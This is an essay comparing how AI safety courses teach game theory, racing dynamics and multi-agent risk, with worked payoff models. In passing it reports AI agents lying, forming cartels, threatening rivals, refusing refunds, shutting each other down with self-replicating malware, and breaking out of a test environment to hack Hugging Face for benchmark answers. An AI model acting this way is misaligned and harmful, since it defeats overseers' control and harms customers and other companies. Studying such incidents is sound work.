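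Mistakes also lower both players' scores. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident in round three, the other retaliates in round four, the first retaliates in round five, and so on. Each then earns 26 over the ten rounds instead of 30. A more forgiving strategy would avoid these losses but would be easier to exploit.

### From a generous shopkeeper to cartels

The Foundation bases its picture of accommodating models on a real case. For Part 2, participants read how Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small office shop in 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and employees talked it into discounts and free goods. When one employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the employee discount, Claudius announced that it would drop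 discount codes, but it brought the codes back within days.

A shop is a mixed-motive setting, but Claudius behaved as if only the customer's interests mattered. The Foundation asks participants to predict how Claudius would act if its developers trained it to do better.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business later became largely profitable through newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, without any special training. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that both were lenient with customers because they had been trained to be helpful. The shop's results up to the end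 of 2025 therefore supported the Foundation's statement.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models Anthropic used in that second phase, behaved very differently in a laboratory test. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas against each other: Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, a smaller Qwen model and the older GPT-4o.

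The games were the prisoner's dilemma and three related ones. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay for something that benefits all of them. In the trust game, one player can invest and the other can share or keep the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, each of two players gains by naming a price just below the other's.

When the models played only once, the recent ones almost always defected. Only GPT-4o often cooperated. It did so about half the time in three of the games, but contributed to the public good in only about a fifth of cases. Models without reasoning defected too, although earlier studies had attributed models' lower cooperation to reasoning.

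Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, so the result shows that the models will act selfishly if told to, not that they are selfish without such instructions. Many owners will give their agents similar instructions, and a model's friendly manner in a shop is weak evidence of how it will behave under them.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how some Claude models behaved worse under competition in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between AI-run vending businesses. They lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8.

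This is close to an answer to the Foundation's exercise about Claudius. Developers tried to make an agent harder to exploit, as the Foundation had predicted, and got one that exploited others. A training decision was enough to cause this, without natural selection among products. Anthropic could reverse the decision, which supports Boudry and Friederich's view that developers remain in control. This case doesn't settle whether a company would reverse it if the ruthless agent earned more, which is a question about racing.

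Anderson also reports an experiment in which Anthropic gave several Claude agents conflicting instructions about the same codebase, such as which programming language to convert it to. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some used self-replicating malware. The Foundation's statement therefore fairly described the shopkeeper in 2025, but it is out of date as a general claim about language models. Most of the evidence against it comes from simulations and tests. In the real incidents that Anderson discusses, including an attack by OpenAI agents on another company, the agents did harm by working together.

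### Changing the rules instead of the agents

Part 5 covers infrastructure such as contracts, mediators and reputation systems. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues test the same ideas by rerunning their games with four such mechanisms. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

A contract can change these payoffs. If both players agree that a defector pays the other 2, a lone defector keeps 1 and the cooperator gets 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out. Each player now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

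A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates the decision to it. It might promise to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect otherwise. Two players who delegate get 2 each, while a player who refuses and defects gets only 1 because the mediator also defects.

Repetition lets players punish the same partner later. In the experiment, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, above the 50% that cooperation requires with these payoffs. Reputation works when partners change, because new partners can look up what a player did before. In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation between selfish players, though for reputation the strongest version of this result requires the fuller kind of record.

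In practice, they differed widely. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The first column shows the average when the six models are equally common. For the second, Tewolde and colleagues simulated 1,000 rounds of selection, in which users switch to models that earn more.

| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
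| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.321 | not tested |
| Reputation, with partners' records | 0.227 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed the one model that sometimes cooperated, which is the outcome Hendrycks fears. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the same selection led to almost complete cooperation. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, so they cooperated because the rules made it pay off for a self-interested model, not because they had become kinder.

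This is stronger evidence than the tit-for-tat example because the players were real language models, but the simulation had only six of them and no new ones could arise, so nothing like the variant that defects in the last round could appear. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so a population with too few cooperators could get stuck there. For contracts and mediation, the models themselves proposed the terms and voted on them, and Tewolde warns in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that other versions could change the ranking.

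Reputation did worst, although many human markets rely on it. Models were less willing to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. A fuller record made the results worse, perhaps because the models could not tell what the extra history meant. In Part 5, the Cooperative AI Foundation presents IDs for AI agents as a way to make reputation systems easier to run. CoopEval suggests that knowing who a partner is and what it did may not be enough unless agents also agree on what counts as good conduct.

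Models also struggled with simpler cooperation problems. In a stag hunt, where no player gains by defecting against a cooperator, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the better equilibrium. When contracts were available, Claude was sometimes too generous, much like the shopkeeper, and averaged only 0.557.

### How cooperation research could backfire

All these mechanisms can also support collusion. The original game could describe two shops instead of two developers, with "careful" and "hasty" replaced by "high price" and "low price" and the payoffs unchanged. The shops do best together by keeping prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other. A contract that punishes undercutting raises their payoffs from 1 to 3 each, while their customers pay higher prices. CoopEval would score this cartel as a complete success. Tewolde acknowledges the problem and plans to study whether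 the mechanisms also help agents collude against third parties.

In Part 7, the Cooperative AI Foundation teaches that there is no clear technical line between cooperation and collusion, and that the difference lies mainly in who else is affected. Part 7 also covers four abilities that help agents cooperate but can make them more dangerous.

The first is commitment, which makes threats believable as well as promises. It can also start a commitment race. Suppose two agents must divide 100 and would normally settle on 50 each. If one commits first to accepting nothing below 70, the other does best to take 30. Each therefore has a reason to commit as early as possible, before learning anything about the other. If both commit to accepting nothing below 70, no division satisfies them and both get nothing. Participants read about this in Clifton's research agenda, which Ngo had already assigned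 in 2022.

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, helps an agent find a deal that suits both sides. It also helps the agent deceive and manipulate others. Punishment maintains norms, as when tit-for-tat stops cooperating with a defector, but it can also be used to coerce.

Opponent shaping means influencing how another agent learns. In Part 4, the Cooperative AI Foundation explains it with two friends choosing between concerts, where one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 if they go together to the concert that friend prefers, 1 if they go together to the other, and 0 if they go alone. If the friend who prefers Stravinsky always chooses it, the other gets nothing from choosing Bach and learns to choose Stravinsky too. The first friend then gets 2 every time and the second gets 1. An agent could use the same technique to teach others to cooperate,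 even without control over their design.

These concerns are older than the course. The organisers argued for "differential progress" in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, which means improving the skills that reliably benefit society rather than those that are dangerously dual-use. The idea comes from a wider debate about the order in which technologies arrive. Seat belts, for example, would have saved more lives if they had come before fast cars.

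It is hard to apply to cooperation, because somebody has to predict which skills will do more good than harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation says there is no clear answer yet. It advises researchers to consider the risks when choosing or publishing a project, and to consult colleagues who care about safety. This is sensible but leaves nearly every decision to individual judgment. If a researcher holds back a risky result, a less cautious group may also publish it first, so following the advice is itself a collective action problem.

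In the longest exercise of the part, 45 minutes, participants go back through the papers from earlier parts and look for any that have no possible downside. Even agent IDs are doubtful, because while they would let an honest agent avoid known cheats, they would also let cartel members recognise each other and punish anyone who cut prices. In the first version of the course, this subject came before norms and institutions, so participants had seen fewer of the techniques when they considered the dangers. The new order makes the exercise possible, but participants now spend three parts learning how to promote cooperation before they study in depth when it might be better not to.

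## BlueDot Impact's courses, 2025 and 2026

The 2022 technical course had no week on racing, but BlueDot Impact's current introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, introduces the subject in its first unit. BlueDot says this is where "most people start". The course is free and takes 25 hours, over five days or five weeks. For each of the five units, participants spend three hours reading and writing and two hours in a video discussion with about eight others. BlueDot has trained 12,000 people across all its courses, so its choice of opening subject reaches many newcomers.

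### Two versions of the opening unit

The earlier version of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course began with a unit called "Racing to a Better Future". A lesson on how to steer the race took up 45 of the unit's 130 minutes, and the rest was mostly about what a good future would look like.

BlueDot Impact's lesson *Steering the race to AGI* has three required texts. *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically*, by the journalist Sigal Samuel, is the closest to the developers' game. Samuel's main example is Anthropic, which Hendrycks also uses in his textbook. Samuel wants governments to change the incentives, because even a company whose founders wanted it to be careful has to please investors and keep up with rivals. In the commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, analysts at the research organisation RAND doubt that states' threats to sabotage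 a rival's AI projects would keep the peace as nuclear deterrence did.

The remaining text, Helen Toner's *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI*, complicates the other two. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, worries that many safety proposals depend on central control. She would like safety measures that leave room for experiment and for many independent actors. Participants therefore learn early that putting one body in charge to end a race has drawbacks.

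The later version of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, online by September 2026, begins with a unit called "The Race to AGI". One of the unit's four lessons is "Competition and coordination problems", and another is about responding to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. In that incident, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* recounts, a group of OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark. Judging by the word "responding" and the lesson's place in the unit on the race, it seems to cover what people should do about such events, though BlueDot could have used a case with several AI agents to teach multi-agent risk.

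In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, a participant who works on science and innovation in Nigeria lists incentives and coordination failures among "the real drivers" of how AGI will turn out, which is the message the course intended to convey.

### Gradual disempowerment loses its lesson

The third unit, "Pathways to Harm", changed more. In the earlier version, BlueDot offered four options: power concentration, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. The options on gradual disempowerment and infrastructure each took 85 minutes, much longer than the other two.

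BlueDot Impact's *Option 2* required a summary of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, with the full paper as optional reading. It also required *The Intelligence Curse* by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who compare advanced AI to oil. Governments that live off oil often neglect their citizens because they don't need them as workers or taxpayers, and Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on companies and states. The third required text was *AI and Leviathan* by Samuel Hammond (not the Hammond who was lead author on the multi-agent report). Hammond's concern is partly the opposite. He fears that private people and groups will adopt AI faster than the state does and overwhelm its institutions, after which order may break down or governments may become much more intrusive.

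Christiano's *What failure looks like* also returned, as optional reading in a lesson on how people lose influence. That lesson suits the essay's first story better than the technical course's weeks on faulty training did.

Participants could easily miss all of this by picking another option. The lesson before the options, *Map the threat landscape*, required *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, but no text devoted to gradual disempowerment. *Option 1* required the report again. Tom Davidson, the critic who thinks concentrated power is more likely than everybody losing control, co-wrote the report.

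The unit on remedies did not fit gradual disempowerment well either. Its three layers of defence were to prevent dangerous AI training, constrain dangerous capabilities and withstand dangerous actions. But in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, every AI system may be obedient and harmless when judged alone. BlueDot Impact's plan for a new range of courses had a further heading, "adapt and thrive", with economic policy reform as one example. That is closer to what would be needed in that scenario, but AGI Strategy had no lesson under that heading.

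BlueDot Impact's *Layer 1*, on training, included two readings on racing, which together took half an hour. One was an open letter calling for an international AI treaty to stop the race. The other was a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of building AGI to stay ahead of China.

In the later version, the harms are loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. Gradual disempowerment no longer has its own lesson. It could still be a reading under loss of control or authoritarianism, since it has elements of both, but BlueDot's public outline lists only lesson titles. The fourth unit now includes "Pacing and alternative strategies" and a lesson on objections, so the race has also become more prominent among the remedies.

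### A governance unit on races and power

Participants who want more can take BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*, a course of about 40 hours in six units. In an earlier outline, the fourth unit, "Race Conditions, Power Concentration and Governance in the Limit", had two reading lessons of 140 and 80 minutes and an hour-long exercise. BlueDot has since merged the two lessons into one of 220 minutes. Of two texts by the physicist Michael Nielsen, the one that was optional in *Reframing the debate* is now required, and the one that was required is now optional.

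The merged lesson, *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion*, has six required readings. Three are about AI that speeds up research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress in a few years, which would force people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Its examples include AI-enabled autocracies and races to grab resources in space.

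The main text on racing is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, by cyberattack or even by bombing its data centres, and the expectation of sabotage would deter such attempts. BlueDot's commentator calls it perhaps "the most concrete attempt to work within race dynamics", but objects that the red lines are unclear, that states would struggle to observe each other's projects, and that sabotage only delays progress.

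So in 2026 BlueDot requires participants to read Hendrycks, and assigns him for his theory of deterrence. Nothing in the commentary concerns natural selection.

The other two required texts question what governance is for. Nielsen argues that the deepest danger is the power that knowledge gives to whoever has it, whether or not AI escapes control. Ngo, who designed the original technical course, compares centralised agents, which are more efficient, with distributed ones, which are more robust. BlueDot's commentator applies this comparison to governance, saying that people who have read about coups and arms races may want strong central oversight, which can itself lead to abuse. The commentator notes that this application is not Ngo's.

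*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is optional reading, and BlueDot recommends only the overview, for its list of failure modes. The overview barely mentions selection. Gradual disempowerment also appears in the optional reading, in an article on extreme power concentration.

In BlueDot Impact's *Exercise* for the unit, participants assume that an intelligence explosion has begun and that states and companies are competing harder than before. They take the governance proposal they like best, find the point where it would fail first, and redesign it. They then write a one-page brief on what the proposal needs to become and what that would cost. The exercise is good practice for policy work, but participants can complete it without stating what either rival would gain by breaking an agreement, even though the right redesign often depends on that.

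Both courses teach racing through essays and discussion. Racing is more prominent than in the 2023 governance course, but formal game theory is harder to find, at least in the public materials. On the scale above, Frontier AI Governance gets a (d). The earlier AGI Strategy gets a narrow (c) because *Gradual Disempowerment* treats selection as a background force, but only participants who chose that option read about it. The later version's lesson titles support a (d). BlueDot's separate technical course could treat these subjects differently.

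### What a model of two states adds

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a model that would fit into the opening unit. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and acceleration, which means moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one will develop AGI first and get A, while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is below one half. If at least one accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, where c represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

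With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, each country expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 if both keep to the baseline. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 − c = 82 − c, and its rival expects 58 − c. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a low and a high value of c.

| What the two countries do | c = 8 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 62 |
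| Its rival accelerates alone | 50 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 62 | 50 |

The type of game depends on whether the advantage from accelerating, g = (0.5 − x)(A − B), is larger than c. Here g is 0.2 × 60 = 12. With c = 8, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 20, a country prefers to keep to the baseline if its rival does, and the game is a stag hunt.

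The same numbers determine how much trust an agreement needs. Let r be the probability a country gives to its rival keeping to the baseline. Accelerating always brings an edge of g = 12, but it causes the loss c only if the rival wasn't already accelerating. Restraint is therefore better if r × c > g, which means r > g/c. With c = 20, a country must be more than 60% sure that its rival will keep to the baseline. With c = 120, it must be more than 10% sure. With c = 8, no amount of trust is enough, because g/c is above 1.

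Inspections raise r, but they don't help if c is below g. Sharing the benefits lowers g. If the loser received 70 instead of 40, g would fall to 6, and even c = 8 would be enough to turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. As BlueDot noted in 2023, the hard part is making a promise to share believable.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks the same way. If one believes c is 8 and the other believes it is 20, the first accelerates whatever the second does, and the second's best response is to accelerate too. One country's low estimate is enough to start a race, so research that persuades only the more cautious country achieves little.

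The model may also overstate how hard the race is to stop, because it assumes that the full cost c applies as soon as one country accelerates and that a second accelerating country adds nothing to it. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium even if c is enormous. Suppose instead that c is 20 and the second country adds another 15. If the rival accelerates, joining in then yields 35 and holding back yields 38, so restraint is best whatever the rival does. In the discussion below *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, its author makes a similar point: if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, pausing can become the only equilibrium at high levels of risk.

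### When the rival can respond

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In each round it stays away with probability p, and both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose they agree to keep to the baseline, and each will accelerate for good once the other has done so. Keeping the agreement is then the better choice if

c + p(C − D)/(1 − p) > (1 − p)g + p(F − D)

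where C is the interim return in a round in which both keep to the baseline, D the return if both accelerate, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone.

If the interim returns are all equal, the condition simplifies to c > (1 − p)g. With c = 8 and g = 12, cooperation holds as long as AGI has less than a two-thirds chance of arriving in a given round. A country that cheats has an advantage only until its rival reacts, and from then on both face the risk of acceleration.

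A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within a year and the rival needs a year to react, (1 − p)g is 9.6, which is above 8, so the agreement fails. If inspections cut the reaction time to six months, and the chance of arrival is the same in each round, that chance is about 55% per round. (1 − p)g then falls to 6.6, and the agreement can hold. Faster detection doesn't help if cheating is profitable enough before AGI arrives. With p at one half and the other interim returns at zero, a lone accelerator that earned more than 4 in a round from better products would break the agreement.

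Neither version lets a country attack its rival's project. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a single-round game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation brings the highest growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the threat of sabotage to keep states from making a bid for dominance. In Root's opening game, the sabotage happens, and both sides would like to avoid the waste. A participant who compared the two could ask what would make a state refrain from sabotage while its rival holds back, which is a sharper question about deterrence than whether red lines are clear.

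### Firms that divide their money between speed and safety

States may determine how fast AI is developed, but companies build it, and there are more than two of them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. When the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI for a firm goes from positive to negative, but firms still race.

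A toy version, much simpler than the paper's model, shows how this can happen, though it sounds irrational. Each of n equal firms puts a share σ of its resources into speed and the rest into safety, and its chance of being first is proportional to its speed. The risk of catastrophe, d, is 5% if the winner put everything into safety and 15% if it put everything into speed, so d = 0.05 + 0.1σ. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to its rivals, and catastrophe is worth −9 to everyone.

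A firm that raises its speed by 1% raises its chance of winning by (n − 1)/n² of a percentage point. Each unit of that chance is worth 1 − d, because catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins. But in the 1/n of cases where the firm would have won anyway, the risk of catastrophe rises by σ/10 of a percentage point, and each unit of risk lowers the firm's payoff by 10, the difference between a safe win and catastrophe. The two effects balance when (n − 1)(1 − d) = nσ.

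| Firms | Share spent on speed | Risk of catastrophe | Expected value of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 9.5% | +0.05 |
| 3 | 59% | 10.9% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 70% | 12.0% | −0.20 |
| 10 | 78% | 12.8% | −0.28 |

Winning is worthwhile only if the risk is below 10%. With two firms racing, the risk stays just under that level, and with three it goes over. All three firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, which would give each a payoff of 0. But no firm gains by quitting on its own. A firm that quits has an expected payoff of −0.98, because one of its rivals will build AGI anyway, while a firm that stays in has an expected payoff of −0.69.

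Unlike the toy version, the full model includes how much money each firm has. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances.

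The case for mergers conflicts with the worry about power in BlueDot's governance unit. In the toy version, going from five firms to two cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points. A participant could compare that reduction with the added danger that one of two very powerful companies helps someone seize control. The essays on centralisation describe the same conflict but don't give a way to weigh the two risks.

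### The case against a fixed dilemma

People who think the race cannot stop usually assume both that the winner takes everything and that nobody can enforce a treaty. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one of them as saying that "there is no pause button". The post's main answer is that the race becomes a stag hunt when the probability of doom is above W/(W + D), where W is how good victory would be and D is how bad catastrophe would be. It notes that the heads of Anthropic and xAI, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have both put that probability at 10% or more, which reaches the threshold if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good.

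The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, because if the other side has really paused, there is nobody to lose to. Fear of losing to China is the usual reason for racing, and that fear matters when a side isn't sure that the other has paused.

The post's model gives the size of this effect. Let W be 1, D be 9 and the risk q be 20%. If the rival pauses, building alone is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so pausing is better by 1. If the rival builds, joining in is better by 0.8 × (1 + L)/2, where L is how bad it is to lose to a safe rival. With L = 1, a side should pause if it is more than 44% sure that the other will. With L = 5, it needs to be more than 71% sure. Speeches that make losing seem worse raise L, which makes a mutual pause harder to reach but doesn't turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

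*Against Racing to AGI* disputes the payoffs that supporters of racing assume. It argues that racing would raise the risk of catastrophe, partly by making nuclear powers nervous, and would leave safety researchers less able to do useful work. It also questions whether the winner could dominate everyone else. In the RAND model's terms, c is higher and A − B smaller than supporters of racing believe, and both differences move the game towards a stag hunt. The essay favours international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence.

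All these models treat slower development as safer, which may be wrong. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest danger comes from the race or from the ambiguous period before AGI, when states cannot tell how close their rivals are. If the ambiguous period is worse, an agreement that lengthens it has a drawback that c leaves out. The contributors also think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. One idea in the collection is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses, but this way out of the race would still require rivals to agree on rules.

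## University courses, 2024 to 2026

The general AI safety courses at Harvard, Stanford and Princeton barely cover game theory. Students who want to learn how AI agents interact mostly have to take a separate course on multi-agent systems, where AI risk is rarely the main subject.

The courses compared here ran between autumn 2024 and late 2026, and nearly all have a public schedule that lists each session. They are not a random sample. Most belong to North American computer science departments, and courses whose schedules require a login are missing.

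The newest full schedules are from autumn 2025, but shorter descriptions exist for 2026. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026) is about machine-learning methods for aligning an agent's goals with human values. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group for students at MIT, has units on whether developers specify the right goal and whether the system then learns it. Both descriptions start from a single AI system, as Ngo's course did in 2022.

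### Three general courses

Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) has 13 lectures, none of them on game theory, racing or interaction between AI systems. The nearest topic is "strategic stability & escalation risks", which shares a November lecture with autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Harvard lists about 35 texts for the lectures on model training, self-improvement and scheming. Judging by their titles, none is about racing, multi-agent risk or selection.

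Boaz Barak, who taught the course, had wanted to cover some of this. His planning post, *Call for suggestions*, listed an arms race among the ways AI could go wrong and nuclear arms control among the fields worth learning from. A few weeks into the term, in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak (2025) described the class as a "breadth course" and a "tasting menu". He wrote that many of the topics deserved their own course, but that he wasn't sure he wanted to change the format.

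The course's breadth explains why no topic got much time, but not why this one got none while content policies and emotional reliance on AI had a lecture each. Barak's own account suggests that his contacts and expertise also influenced the choice of topics. He works part-time on alignment at OpenAI, finds it easier to get speakers from there, and knows its training methods especially well. His confirmed guests from elsewhere came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three organisations that test or control AI models. A teacher who knew more game theorists would probably have chosen different topics.

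Harvard required proficiency with proofs and probability, so difficult mathematics was not the obstacle. Barak announced in Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) that applicants had to submit a homework assignment to get a seat.

Harvard gets an (e) on the scale above, but this rating is not very certain. Barak planned to move material on responsible scaling, meaning companies' rules for handling more dangerous models, to an October lecture called "Capabilities vs. Safety". That lecture could easily have covered racing, since a company that keeps such rules may fall behind one that has none.

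Stanford's CS120 had no lecture title that mentioned multi-agent systems in 2024. In 2025, multi-agent systems shared one of the course's 18 lectures with adversarial vulnerabilities and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. This grouping suits some multi-agent risks, such as harmful instructions that spread from one agent to another, but it suits a price cartel less well because nobody in a cartel is attacking an AI system.

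CS120 also had a guest lecture on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Suppose an AI system has to choose one of three policies, A, B or C, for three users. One user ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whatever the system picks, a majority would prefer another policy. The conflict is among the users, so it would remain even if the system were perfectly obedient and had no rivals. Judging by its lecture titles, CS120 gets a narrow (d).

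Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025) spent one of its 12 meetings on multi-agent systems, simulations and alignment. About seven of the eleven works suggested for that meeting are about AI systems that interact, including Hammond and colleagues' report and the hide-and-seek experiment. The readings for other weeks include papers on malicious prompts that pass between language models, contracts between learning agents, and military escalation by language models. In total, about ten of the term's roughly 130 entries are about interacting AI systems. The readings on regulation also include *United States v. RealPage*, an antitrust case about software that landlords used to set rents. No title is about developers racing each other.

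Students chose what to read from these lists, so a student could pass the course without reading the multi-agent report. Each had to join two debates and write responses to at least four papers. In a debate, one student presented a paper, two defended it and two criticised it, and the audience scored the paper before and after.

Three entries are listed under Hendrycks's name, all about getting AI systems to behave ethically. The evolutionary argument is not among them. It would have suited the format well because its defenders and critics disagree about one identifiable step. Princeton narrowly qualifies for a (c) because it offers Hammond and colleagues' report, which has four pages on selection.

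### A governance course with more to read

Students of law and politics at Stanford had more assigned reading on game theory, racing and multi-agent risk than students in the technical courses. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) sets out 20 lectures for a class open to lawyers, political scientists and computer scientists.

Racing comes up in the first lecture, which requires *AI 2027*, a 71-page scenario in which American and Chinese developers compete to build ever stronger AI. For the lecture on US policy, students read the White House's action plan, subtitled "Winning the Race". The lecture on national security requires an essay called "The Real AI Race", while an older essay on the dangers of zero-sum thinking is only supplementary. Most of these readings treat the race as a given, and no lecture covers the game theory students would need to question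 it.

One lecture is on AI agents and multi-agent dynamics. Its five readings total 179 pages, and Hammond and colleagues' report accounts for 52 of them. Persily and Reich expected students to finish the reading before class, so this is the clearest case of a university course that requires the report. It supports a (c) if students reached the pages on selection pressures.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks's paper on deterrence, is the last of 16 readings and is covered in the last lecture. BlueDot also requires it. Law students were not expected at the final two classes.

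### Courses on multi-agent systems

The University of Waterloo's seminar *CS886* (2025) opens with two papers on cooperative AI. One, "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", was optional reading on the early list that other teachers adapted from Cambridge. About seven of the 12 meetings cover how agents with their own interests learn, bargain and cooperate. Much of this material, including inequality aversion, tax policy and public deliberation, is also in the Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum. Students also read the paper that introduced GovSim, the benchmark of shared fishing grounds and pastures.

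Three later meetings of the Waterloo course cover aligning AI with human preferences. Harvard's list includes three of the papers from those meetings, on methods for training language models, but none of Waterloo's papers on cooperation.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) is much more mathematical. Its 19 teaching sessions cover kinds of equilibrium, algorithms that learn to play games, and proofs that some equilibria are hard to compute. None is about AI risk. The course ran again a year later. According to MIT CSAIL's *6.S890 Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2025), standard training methods do worse when several agents learn at once, and can even produce chaotic results.

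A small example shows how two agents with simple goals and sensible training methods can move away from equilibrium only because both are learning at the same time. One agent controls a number x and tries to make the product xy small. The other controls y and tries to make the same product large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. At each step, both agents adjust their numbers in the direction that helps them, by a tenth of the other's number. From any other starting point, the pair circles the equilibrium and ends up about 0.5% further away after each step. After 1,000 steps, it is roughly 145 times as far away as at the start.

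A course at the University of Washington has weeks on coordination between people and AI and on social learning. Students in a 2025 seminar at the National University of Singapore study how agents with different goals can cooperate through norms, institutions and negotiation. Carleton University's *Multiagent Systems* (autumn 2026) covers voting, auctions and fair division.

Carnegie Mellon University offered a course on cooperation among AI agents in spring 2025. The university's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), led by Vincent Conitzer, describes the course as "a bit broader" than the lab's own research. The public description is too short to grade, but the lab's research agenda has the same name as the course and is probably a good guide to the course's core content.

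### Why aligning each agent may not be enough

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a game in which two agents share our goals almost completely and still produce the worst possible result. The paper uses this game to answer people who work on aligning single systems and might think game theory becomes unnecessary once every AI system shares our goals.

The two agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service's quality is the lower of the two numbers, and people care only about that quality. Each agent's payoff is that quality, plus a bonus of 4 if its own number is the lower one or 2 if the numbers are equal.

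If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 gets 10, so 7 and 7 is not an equilibrium. If both choose 6, each gets 8, and an agent that drops to 5 gets 9. The same incentive to drop by one exists at every level above 0. The only equilibrium is 0 and 0, where the service is worthless and each agent gets 2.

The equilibrium is still 0 if the scale runs from 0 to 700 and the bonus stays at 4. Each agent's payoff then never differs from the human goal by more than 0.6% of the scale, whereas the same bonus on a scale of 7 hardly looks like good alignment.

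In the traveller's dilemma, agents might in practice stop undercutting each other long before they reach the lowest claim. CoopEval includes this game, but its models had instructions to maximise their own points, so the results don't show what nearly aligned agents would do.

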